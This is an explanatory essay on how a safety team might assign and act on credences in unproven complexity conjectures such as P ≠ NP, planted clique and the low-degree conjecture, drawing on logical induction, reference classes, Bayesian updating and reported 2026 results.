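In an imaginary stock market, the reasoner announces a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement each day, and must buy or sell at that price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents represents a credence of 0.9. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every statement that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

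A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in this market, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that there is some price at which traders neither buy nor sell. Without continuity, there might be no such price for a sentence such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, because it would be false.

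The remaining step is to define what it means to beat the market. A trader may hold shares in statements that nobody has settled, so their value is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the holdings in every "world", meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ (including the cash paid or received), $D_n$ is the set of theorems published by day $n$, and $W$ is a world, the possible values are

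$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}.$$

A trader exploits the market if it can make an unlimited amount of money while risking no more than a fixed amount.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5. After that, every purchase is certain to gain 50 cents, so the profit grows without limit and the trader exploits the market. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is called a logical inductor.

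Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. The program combines all the efficient traders into one fund, with less money behind those further down the list, and each day sets prices at which the fund can make almost nothing. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient trader could spot, that trader would get rich, so the prices must eventually reflect it. For instance, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. If a short program generates an endless list of theorems that are hard to prove, the prices of new ones eventually start near $1, long before their proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

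This answers the charge that a credence of 0.95 in a provable conjecture must be irrational, but it doesn't give the executive a number to use. The criterion concerns prices over infinitely many days, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing them on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets it. If the executive has to decide by 1 March, two markets could both meet the criterion even if one priced P ≠ NP at 1 cent every day until then and the other priced it at 99 cents.

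Waiting doesn't solve this, because although the price of every provable statement eventually approaches $1, there is no computable formula for how long each one will take. A computer could use such a formula to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible. The program is also far too slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Their criterion is a test of a method of forming credences over unlimited time, whereas a safety team needs one credence by a deadline.

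### Frequencies and the reference-class problem

Another way to assign a probability is to measure how often statements of the same kind turn out to be true. The figures for 2,047 came from this method, which works there because there are many similar numbers and anyone can check which of them are prime.

General statements can be assigned probabilities too. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses Kurt Gödel's example that, for every $n$, a nonzero digit appears between the $n$th and $n^2$th digits of π. Gödel thought the probability of this statement approached 1 as one checked more cases. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask when the probability passed 0.999. The question does make sense if the digits behave like random ones. In that case, someone who has checked the cases up to $n=10$ can put the chance of any failure below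 1 in $10^{100}$, because the next case fails only if more than 100 consecutive digits are zero, and later cases are far less likely to fail. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the digits behave like random ones.

P ≠ NP has no such model behind it, and it belongs to many reference classes, which may have very different success rates. It is a famous open problem, a statement that most experts believe, a claim that no fast algorithm exists, and a comparison between two broad classes of problems. Even the few hardness conjectures mentioned so far that were settled in autumn 2026 give several rates. Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP turned out to be true, and ETH and SETH false, which suggests a rate of one half. However, a single algorithm refuted both ETH and SETH, and counting them as one failure gives two thirds. A class containing only VP ≠ VNP, the closest relative of P ≠ NP, has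 a rate of 100%.

The frequency with which similar conjectures have proved true depends on which conjectures count as similar. This is the reference-class problem, and it also arises for ordinary events. A young person who drives a sports car belongs to the class of young drivers and the class of sports-car drivers, which have different accident rates. An insurer can use the rate for young drivers of sports cars, because there are many of them. Narrowing the class for P ≠ NP soon leaves only one or two conjectures, too few to estimate a frequency.

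MacFie argues that the difficulty is greater for mathematical statements. They differ in ways that affect whether they are true, so their truth values aren't like repeated draws from the same urn. In 1884, Gottlob Frege made a similar complaint about induction in arithmetic. For a single statement, the best possible estimate is its truth value, 0 or 1. MacFie concludes that we can meaningfully assess only a method that assigns credences across a set of statements, and choosing the set is partly subjective.

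Garrabrant and colleagues give a condition for when a class of statements is good enough. They treat a sequence of statements as random, with a given rate of truth, if no feasible way of selecting or reweighting its members changes that rate in the long run. Statements about distant digits of π probably meet this condition, but hardness conjectures probably don't. Even a rough division of those conjectures into broad separations and precise claims about running times might change the rate, and there are too few conjectures to tell whether it does.

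Settled conjectures may also be a misleading sample, because false hardness conjectures tend to be easier to settle than true ones. Suppose 90 of 100 hardness conjectures are true, and mathematicians settle half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They would then have nine proofs and five refutations, so only 64% of the settled conjectures would be true, compared with 90% of all 100. If AI systems become much better at proving lower bounds, this bias could shrink or even reverse.

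A safety team can estimate the probability that a conjecture is true from how often similar past conjectures turned out to be true, but it should try several reasonable classes of similar conjectures and report the range. If the decision to approve the system depends on which class the team chose, the record of past conjectures isn't enough to support that decision. Expert estimates may help narrow the range, although experts also have to decide which past cases are relevant.

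### Probabilities for a hidden clique

Some mathematical questions do come with a natural distribution, such as the search for the 200-person planted clique in the million-person network described earlier. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak asks what probability an observer who can see the whole network should assign to person 17 being in the clique.

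Frequentists define a probability as the fraction of times something happens over repeated samples, so they would judge an algorithm by how often it finds the clique across many networks. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which lets them ask how likely it is that person 17 in this network belongs to the clique. But the network almost certainly determines who is in the clique, so an observer with unlimited computing power would answer 0 or 1. Barak suggests asking what someone with limited computing power should believe.

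Before looking at the network, the observer can give person 17 a probability of 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, of being in the clique. Counting friends is an easy way to get some evidence. Because coin tosses decide friendships, an ordinary person has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Clique members have about 100 more on average, because they are friends with all 199 other members instead of about half of them. If person 17 has 501,000 friends, that count is about 1.46 times as likely for a member as for anyone else, so the probability rises to about 1 in 3,400. The observer could also count triangles of friends and other patterns, but the calculations soon become very complicated.

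Barak proposes that such estimates should be calibrated, meaning that they are right on average when networks really are generated this way. Assigning everyone a probability of 1 in 5,000 passes that test while ignoring the network, so the estimates should also be consistent with whatever the observer can efficiently work out. For example, if persons 17 and 27 aren't friends, the probability that both are in the clique must be 0.

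If the planted clique conjecture is true, an observer with limited computing power will give person 17 some chance of being in the clique even when the network has none. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. He and five colleagues constructed consistent estimates of this kind for networks with no planted clique, and used them to prove that a powerful family of algorithms called sum-of-squares can't solve the problem efficiently.

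The same two readings apply to the company's signing key. A frequentist asks what fraction of the generator's keys are easy to break, and an average-case hardness assumption is a claim about that fraction. A Bayesian can also ask how likely the key in use is to be easy to break, given any easy checks the company has run on it. In both cases the key generator supplies the starting probabilities. Conjectures have no comparable generator, so Barak's approach can give a credence that person 17 is in the clique but not that the planted clique problem is hard. Barak thinks that a full theory of probability for observers with limited computing power "is still waiting to be discovered".

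### Acting on a credence

People who have to make decisions that depend on a conjecture can't avoid relying on something like a credence in it, even though the conjecture is simply true or false. MacFie defines credences by the bets a person would accept. On this definition, someone with credence 0.9 in a statement regards 90 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Engineers routinely make such bets, although they don't usually describe them that way.

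Suppose a second safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if the signature scheme's hardness assumption failed in practice. If the engineer's credence in the assumption is $p$, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 50$ million dollars, which is less than $1 million only if $p$ is above 0.98. An engineer who cares only about expected cost therefore acts as if $p$ is above 0.98 by skipping the safeguard, or below 0.98 by buying it, even if they refuse to discuss probabilities. The engineer needs to judge only whether $p$ is above 0.98, not its exact value.

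Comparing decisions can expose mistakes even when nobody knows whether the assumption is true. Suppose the company skips this $1 million safeguard but, on another system, spends $5 million to prevent a $50 million loss from the failure of the same assumption. The $5 million purchase makes sense only if $p$ is below 0.9. The company could instead buy the $1 million safeguard and skip the $5 million one. It would still lose $50 million if the assumption failed, but it would save $4 million in either case. Its two decisions therefore amount to a Dutch book against itself, which it can notice without logical omniscience.

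None of this shows that a particular credence is well founded. MacFie cites George Pólya's view that two mathematicians with similar expertise can reasonably differ about how likely a result is. A safety case should therefore give the reasons for its credence, so that a reviewer who disagrees can find the point of disagreement and check whether it would change the decision.

The engineer's decision depends less on the conjecture than on the operational claim. Even a logically omniscient reasoner could be unsure of that claim, since it partly concerns what people and AI systems will discover. The operational claim is also easier to bet on, because a bet that nobody will publish a practical attack on a scheme within a year has a settlement date, while a bet on P ≠ NP may never be settled.

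Settlement dates make it possible to score forecasters. One standard method, the Brier score, gives a forecaster who reports credence $x$ a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if the statement is true and $x^2$ if it is false. A forecaster whose real credence is $y$ expects a penalty of

$$y(1-x)^2 + (1-y)x^2,$$

which is smallest when $x = y$, so exaggerating in either direction doesn't pay. Suppose a team gives credence 0.95 to each of 40 schemes surviving the year without a published practical attack. It should expect about two to fall. If eight fall, and they don't all share the same weakness, the team's next safety case should use a lower number.

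## What counts as evidence for an unproven hardness conjecture

People believe that a problem is hard mainly because many capable researchers have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. They also cite proofs that particular types of algorithm can't solve it, the judgement of specialists, and how well the problem's hardness fits with their other beliefs about computation. A safety team that assigns 0.95 credence to a hardness assumption is relying on some mixture of these. The team can use the discoveries of 2026 to check how reliable each kind of evidence has been.

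### Failed attempts to find an algorithm

Suppose a team starts with credence 0.5 that a problem has a fast algorithm, then learns that researchers have looked for one for decades without success. How far its credence should fall depends on how likely the researchers were to find the algorithm if it existed. If $p$ is the starting credence and $d$ is that probability, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a credence in light of evidence) gives a new credence of

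$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

With $d = 0.9$, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. With $d = 0.3$, it is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A team that thinks these two values of $d$ equally likely should use their average, 0.6, which gives 0.29.

Who searched for an algorithm that would refute the conjecture, and how, matters more than how many years they searched. Suppose the credence that such an algorithm exists starts at 0.5, and each of two groups has a 0.6 chance of finding it if it exists. If the first group fails, the credence falls to 0.29. If the second group works in an unrelated way, the chance that at least one group finds an existing algorithm is 0.84, and the credence falls to 0.14 when both fail. If the second group only repeats the first group's methods, its failure adds no evidence and the credence stays at 0.29.

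P ≠ NP does well by this standard. Because so many problems reduce to one another, people scheduling aircraft, laying out computer chips and colouring maps have all, in effect, been looking for the same algorithm from different directions. But people mostly try algorithms that make sense to them. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) gives an example of one that doesn't. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of a table of who is friends with whom, and reports a clique of size $k$ if two eigenvalues at prime positions in the list differ by more than $1/k$. It doesn't work, but a fast algorithm could be just as strange, and nobody would think of trying it.

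In 2026 AI systems found several algorithms that people had missed. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is one of the most widely used algorithms. It takes about $N \log N$ additions and multiplications for $N$ measurements, and nobody had improved on that growth rate since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has reduced this to about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ and proved that no method of this type can do substantially better. The sixty years without an improvement were therefore only weak evidence that $N \log N$ was the limit.

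An AI success on a problem about colouring the plane suggests why $d$ can be lower than it looks. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four colours aren't enough. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he first heard OpenAI had ruled out five as well, he assumed it had searched cleverly for a larger network. OpenAI had instead used an entirely different approach, based on colourings whose regions are regular enough to measure. People could have searched for larger networks for many more years without learning whether this approach worked.

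These cases show that $d$ was below 1 for human researchers, but they don't give its value, because people failed in all of them. A fair estimate would also count the algorithms people did find. If 25 fast algorithms were known for some class of well-studied problems, and people had found 20 of them and AI systems the other five, $d$ would be at most 0.8 for that class, and lower if there were others that neither had found.

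How much a failed search counts as evidence also depends on what the searchers wanted to find. Going from $\log N$ to $\sqrt{\log N}$ saves a factor of about 4.5 for a million measurements, if hidden constants don't cancel the gain. The algorithm that refuted ETH saves nothing at any size a computer could store, and Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version of it will ever beat CDCL, the method that practical satisfiability programs use. People who spent decades writing such programs would probably not have noticed the ETH algorithm, and wouldn't have wanted it. Their failure to find a faster algorithm is therefore better evidence for an operational claim about 3-SAT than it was for ETH. However, searchers can miss practical results too, as two years of expert review did with the attack on HAWK.

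Failed searches by AI systems count as evidence too. In June, Fortnow pointed out that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress. A safety team could commission such a search and record the model and the amount of computation used. The result would be out of date as soon as a better model appeared.

All of this assumes that anyone who found an algorithm would have published it. When the best researchers have reasons to keep such results secret, the lack of a published algorithm is weaker evidence of hardness. Suppose researchers would have found the algorithm with probability 0.9 but, having found it, would have published it with probability only 0.5. Then $d$ is 0.45, and the credence that the algorithm exists falls from 0.5 only to 0.35. In late November Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back at least one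 major result on breaking codes. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that they were withholding the methods.

### Planted clique and restricted types of algorithm

Mathematicians can sometimes rule out every algorithm of a particular type. The planted clique problem has more such evidence than almost any other average-case problem. The task is to tell a random network of $n$ people from one with a planted clique of $k$ people. The largest clique that arises by chance almost certainly has about $2\log_2 n$ members. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a widely believed form of the conjecture, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or find the planted clique if $k \le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

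Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, assume something different. Their conjecture is that there are constants $0<\alpha<1$ and $0<\delta<1/2$ such that, when the clique has $n^\delta$ members, every algorithm $A$ of size $n^{O(\log^\alpha n)}$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[A(G)=1 \mid G \text{ has no planted clique}]-\Pr[A(G)=1 \mid G \text{ has one}]\Big| \le \tfrac13.$$

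The assumption covers algorithms of somewhat more than polynomial size, but it needs to hold for only one pair of constants. Ghosal and colleagues say that $\alpha = \delta = 0.001$ would be enough. Such a modest assumption is easier to believe but further from any operational claim. A planted clique of $n^{0.001}$ people is larger than the cliques that arise by chance only if the network has more than $2^{14{,}000}$ people.

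The simplest test, counting all the friendships, shows why the square root matters. In a network of a million people, the total varies by about 354,000 from one set of coin tosses to the next. Planting a 200-person clique adds about 10,000 friendships, far too few to notice. Planting a clique of 1,000, the square root of a million, adds about 250,000, and planting one of 5,000 adds about six million. Better tests work for somewhat smaller cliques. The best nearly-linear-time method before 2026, which passes messages between neighbours in the network, works down to about $0.61\sqrt n$, or 610 people in a million.

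Researchers can find smaller cliques by guessing. They pick two people at random and look only at their mutual friends. About a quarter of the population remains, so the square root of its size halves. If both people belong to the clique, nearly all of the clique remains, so it is twice as large relative to that square root. Finding such a pair takes about $n$ guesses, up to a constant factor, so each halving of the clique size multiplies the work by about $n$. The running time stays polynomial for cliques of $0.1\sqrt n$ or $0.01\sqrt n$, but the power of $n$ increases as the fraction gets smaller. No known polynomial-time method works if the clique becomes an ever smaller fraction of $\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows.

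The constants matter a lot at any particular size. For a 200-person clique in a million people, earlier methods took about $n^4 = 10^{24}$ steps, ignoring lower-order factors. At a billion steps a second, that is 32 million years. Kunisky and Mao reduce it to about $n^{3.25}$ steps, which would take one computer about a thousand years, or a thousand computers about one year. Their result is consistent with the conjecture, but an engineer who had based a system on 200-person cliques would still need to replace it.

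For cliques well below the square root, researchers have proved that several types of algorithm fail. A statistical-query algorithm receives only approximate averages, such as the fraction of people who are friends with both person 17 and person 27, and has no access to any individual's list of friends. Sum-of-squares algorithms search for a proof, built from polynomials of limited degree, that no large clique exists. Metropolis algorithms grow a clique by randomly adding and removing people. The low-degree method covers any test that computes a polynomial of limited degree from the list of friendships, such as a count of triangles.

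These are theorems, so no discovery will overturn them, but they can be weaker than a one-line summary suggests. The best sum-of-squares bound shows that the degree-$d$ version can't find cliques of size up to $n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$, where $c$ is a constant. Kunisky and Mao note that this doesn't quite cover every size below $\sqrt n$. For a million people, with $d=4$, $c=1$ and logarithms to base 2, it would cover only cliques of up to two people. The exponent approaches $1/2$ as $n$ grows, but slowly.

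A type of algorithm can also fail because it is a poor one. The standard Metropolis method doesn't find planted cliques even at sizes around $\sqrt n$, where several other polynomial-time methods succeed. Its failure on smaller cliques is therefore almost no evidence that they are hard to find. A lower bound is most informative when the type of algorithm it covers includes the best known algorithms for the problem and for similar problems.

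The lower bounds also overlap as evidence. Under suitable conditions, statistical-query algorithms and low-degree tests have nearly the same power, and the low-degree method grew out of work on sum-of-squares bounds for planted clique. Suppose a team starts with a credence of 0.5 in the conjecture and considers each of three lower bounds twice as likely if the conjecture is true as if it is false. Treating the bounds as independent would raise the team's credence to 0.89, but if all three reflect the same underlying fact, it should be 0.67.

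### The low-degree conjecture

To get from "low-degree polynomials fail" to "every fast algorithm fails", researchers needed a bridge. Samuel Hopkins proposed one in his 2018 doctoral thesis. It uses a measure called the low-degree advantage. If $Q$ is the distribution of purely random networks and $P$ the distribution with something planted, the advantage at degree $D$ is

$$\max_{f \text{ of degree at most } D} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}.$$

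This is the largest gap between the two averages that any such polynomial $f$ can produce, measured in units of $f$'s usual random variation. When $f$ counts friendships and the clique has 200 people, the ratio is about 10,000/354,000, or 0.03.

A problem can be easy even when low-degree polynomials have only a small advantage. Suppose you toss two coins, then set a third to heads exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the three look like independent tosses, so a polynomial of degree 2 can't detect that the first two determine the third. Similarly, if a network obeys rules that each involve thousands of links, no low-degree polynomial can detect them, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds them quickly. Hopkins excluded this case by adding noise, because ordinary elimination fails when a small fraction of the links are replaced by fresh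 coin tosses. He also required that the planted distribution treat all people alike, so that no algorithm could exploit a few special ones.

Under the polynomial-time form of the low-degree conjecture, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the noisy planted network from a random one if the planted distribution has this symmetry and the advantage stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some $c>0$. Under a broader form, a bounded advantage up to degree $D$ rules out any test that takes far fewer than $n^D$ steps. Researchers have used the conjecture to support hardness claims about dozens of problems in statistics and cryptography.

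Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted the broader form of the conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They hid a message in a network using an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover a message despite mistakes, and then shuffled the people in the network. Low-degree polynomials have exactly zero advantage up to a degree close to $n$, so the conjecture implied a nearly exponential running time. A decoder for the code succeeds in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. That is still more than polynomial, so this did not refute the narrower form, which stood for another year.

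*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted that too. In its construction, each person has a hidden string of bits, and a fixed rule determines from two people's strings whether they are friends. Mao chooses the strings so that any small set of friendships looks exactly like independent coin tosses, which makes the low-degree advantage zero.

His test picks about $\log n$ people as anchors and records which anchors each of $\sqrt n$ other people is friends with. It then adds products of entries to each record, such as a 1 if the person is friends with both anchor 3 and anchor 8. In a random network, the lengthened records are almost certainly independent, so no combination of them cancels. In the planted network, the records that noise left unchanged lie in a space too small to hold that many independent ones, so some combination must cancel. Gaussian elimination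 detects this in $O(n^2)$ steps, about the time it takes to read the network once. If hidden constants were 1, a variant would need to check only about 600 of the 500 billion possible friendships among a million people.

Buhai and colleagues point out that, before these results, researchers had counted the lack of a counterexample as an argument for the conjecture. Mao's account of his work shows how quickly such evidence can now become outdated. He asked GPT 5.4 whether some related constructions could have both the required symmetry and a fast decoder, and the answer was no. He changed the approach and reached the final construction after several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6, then sped up the test with GPT 6's help. A team that had recorded GPT 5.4's answer as evidence that no counterexample existed would have been proved wrong within months.

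### How much of the case for planted clique remains

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for planted cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$, and the proof that low-degree polynomials fail on them still holds. But the counterexamples refuted the general principle that made this proof evidence against all fast algorithms. Suppose a team starts with credence 0.5 that planted clique is easy, and used to think that low-degree polynomials would have a 5% chance of failing if it were. Learning that they fail would have lowered the team's credence to 0.05. If the counterexamples raise that 5% to 25%, the credence becomes 0.20, and if they raise it only to 10%, it becomes 0.09.

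The smaller change seems more reasonable. Both counterexamples rely on algebraic structure that their designers built in, and a clique added to a random graph has no obvious structure of that kind. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this. Until somebody does, the judgement that a problem has no such structure depends on what people and AI models have found so far.

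The older case is also partly circular. According to Buhai and colleagues, researchers came to believe the low-degree conjecture by studying problems such as planted clique, where its predictions matched the best known algorithms. Using the conjecture as evidence that planted clique is hard therefore counts the same failure to find algorithms twice.

Cryptographers still use the assumption. Ghosal and colleagues combine it with a second conjecture, about noisy linear equations, to build public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key read it. The second conjecture deserves more suspicion after Mao's result because linear equations are algebraic. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that contrived versions of it are false, but argue that their own equations are too random for those attacks to work. They also mention an earlier encryption scheme based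 on a clique planted in a modified random network. A polynomial-time attack broke that scheme, even though researchers had studied the standard problem for decades.

### Whether P ≠ NP deserves the standing of a scientific law

Physicists trust the conservation of energy, which nobody has derived from axioms, because every attempt to build a perpetual-motion machine has failed and because the rest of physics fits with it. Aaronson once claimed that in another science P ≠ NP would by now have the status of a law of nature. Barak (2012) agrees in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, and argues that researchers who want to understand computation shouldn't discard all evidence short of a proof, and that too much scepticism can harm science.

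P ≠ NP fits some other results impressively well. If every clause in a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, setting the variables by coin tosses satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its literals are false. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every clause. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed 88% instead of 87.5% would therefore prove P = NP. Algorithm designers have reached 7/8 but never passed it, as one would expect if P ≠ NP. One reader of Fortnow's blog argued that if P = NP, researchers ["don't have a good explanation for anything"](Computational Complexity), and that a sceptic should offer a rival theory.

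ETH fitted just as well. For example, it implied that finding a clique of size $k$ takes time that grows roughly like $n^k$, which matched the best known algorithms, and Computational Complexity lists many other results that followed from it. These results were consistent, yet ETH was false. This is partly because reductions linked the problems, so their apparent agreement came from a single failure to find faster algorithms. In 2016 Fortnow argued on Computational Complexity that assumptions such as SETH pointed to extreme hardness because nobody was likely to disprove them soon. One of his examples was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. SETH was refuted ten years later. This removed his argument but didn't supply a faster way to compute edit distance, because the reduction shows only that a fast enough algorithm for edit distance would refute SETH.

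P ≠ NP is a much less precise claim than ETH, so it could be true even if ETH is false. An exponent slightly smaller than ETH allows is enough to refute ETH, but refuting P ≠ NP would take an algorithm that runs in time bounded by a fixed power of $n$.

The comparison with physics also suits the practical claim better than the mathematical one. Newton's laws are still good enough for building bridges, although relativity replaced them. Similarly, Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, distinguishes the formal question of whether P equals NP from the informal one of whether people can solve these problems efficiently. The answers could differ, because P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use. Experience with real programs is direct evidence about the informal question and only indirect evidence about the formal one.

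### Williams's case for doubt

In 2018 Ryan Williams published probabilities for open questions in complexity theory, including a 20% chance that P = NP. Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) says that his reasoning resembled that of Emanuele Viola, who had announced that he believed P = NP. The argument is that results in complexity theory have repeatedly surprised experts, and that researchers have found many clever algorithms but proved few strong lower bounds. If problems are generally easier than they look, 3-SAT might be too.

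Fortnow thought 20% was nearly 20 percentage points too high. Most results had turned out as people expected, he argued, so citing past surprises was like expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. He wrote that the big surprises came in the first two decades after 1971, with none on that scale since the early 1990s. He also thought the shortage of lower bounds was weak evidence, because lower bounds are so much harder to prove.

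The last point still seems right, but the claim about surprises does not, after a year in which researchers refuted ETH and found a matrix multiplication exponent that hardly anyone expected. Fortnow also said that nobody had a non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems, and the ETH refutation weakens this too. If a simple type of computer can check solutions in $T$ steps, the new method finds one in $2^{o(T)}$ steps, where $o(T)/T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows. The saving is tiny and gives almost no evidence about polynomial-time algorithms, but Williams's general argument looks stronger than it did in 2018.

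Fortnow's post quotes two of Williams's other estimates. Williams gave an 80% chance that NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean roughly that every easily described logical truth of a certain kind has a short proof. He gave even odds that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of very fast parallel computation, are equal. The results on ETH, VP ≠ VNP and matrix multiplication don't settle either question, so they can't be used to score these estimates. In a passage quoted on Computer Science Stack Exchange, Williams called his figures "nothing too rigorous" and said that the comparison between problems mattered more.

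Even after a proof, it would be hard to judge whether Williams or Fortnow had the better estimate. Suppose Fortnow's credence in P = NP is 1%, compared with Williams's 20%. A proof of P ≠ NP would favour Fortnow by only 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 1.2, while a proof of P = NP, which both consider unlikely, would favour Williams by 20 to 1. Their disagreement could still be decisive for a safety case, because 20% is 200 times the 0.1% threshold for catastrophe and 1% is ten times it.

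### What experts believe

William Gasarch has polled researchers about P versus NP three times. In 2002, 61% of 100 respondents expected P ≠ NP. The figure was 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it reached 99% among the respondents he classed as experts. The polls don't show how confident each respondent was, so an expert counted in that 99% might be 70% sure or 99.9% sure. The respondents' answers also rest on the failed searches and restricted lower bounds already described, so a team that has weighed those shouldn't give the poll equal weight as separate evidence.

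Agreement among experts is only as good as evidence as the reasons behind it. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, was 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no argument for a larger value either. The exponent is in fact 9/4. In September, Kunisky and Mao had given a conditional result that if $\omega=2$, a nearly-linear-time algorithm can find planted cliques of about $0.33\sqrt n$. The algorithm still works, but the condition was false, so two months later nobody could use the theorem to claim that speed.

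Experts have been even less reliable about timing. On the Computational Complexity blog, Gasarch reviewed his own forecasts of when the Unique Games conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. By January 2026 he was thinking of another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came that year. In June, Fortnow complained that he couldn't get an AI system to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By late November, Anthropic had a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP.

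That proof of VP ≠ VNP provides some evidence for P ≠ NP, though not much. Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that computations restricted to addition and multiplication may be far weaker than ordinary ones. For instance, a fast randomised method can tell whether such a computation ever gives a nonzero answer, while the matching question for even very simple logical circuits is NP-complete. Most researchers also expected VP ≠ VNP before the proof. Suppose someone with credence 0.9 in P ≠ NP thought VP ≠ VNP had probability 0.99 if P ≠ NP and 0.75 otherwise. The proof should raise their credence in P ≠ NP only to about 0.92.

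Most computer scientists still believe that P ≠ NP, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). They disagree much more about when anyone will prove it. On 3 December Fortnow repeated on the Computational Complexity blog that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks nobody has a good approach, and compares pointing language models at the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people once had similar reasons to think nobody would ever prove which way of stacking spheres is best.

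In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson said that he couldn't tell whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia. But after the results of November 2026, he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever", that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

He predicts that the same AI systems will find surprising new algorithms, some of which will break cryptographic schemes now in use. In *Every call* (2026), he says it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived superhuman AI mathematicians intact. Someone can therefore be almost certain that P ≠ NP and still expect particular hardness assumptions to fail.

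## Complexity conjectures that were proved and refuted

In October 2026 a single algorithm refuted two of the most widely used conjectures about running times, the 3SUM hypothesis and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis. The same week, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, whose truth many experts had doubted. If a safety team had consulted specialists in September, the specialists would probably have expressed more confidence in the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses than in the Unique Games conjecture.

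### Two hypotheses about everyday problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −8, −3, 1, 5, 7, for example, −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. The APSP problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of towns in a road network, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ towns. In decades of work on both problems, researchers had improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. The two hypotheses stated that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3SUM in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps or APSP in $n^{3-\varepsilon}$ steps.

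A lot depended on the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lists more than thirty problems tied to one or the other, including finding the second-shortest route between two towns, comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules and packing a knapsack. Some of the reductions are very simple. One problem is to decide, given points on three equally spaced horizontal lines, whether some non-horizontal line passes through one point on each. Points at positions 3, 5 and 7 on successive lines are in line because 3 + 7 = 2 × 5, so the problem is equivalent to 3SUM.

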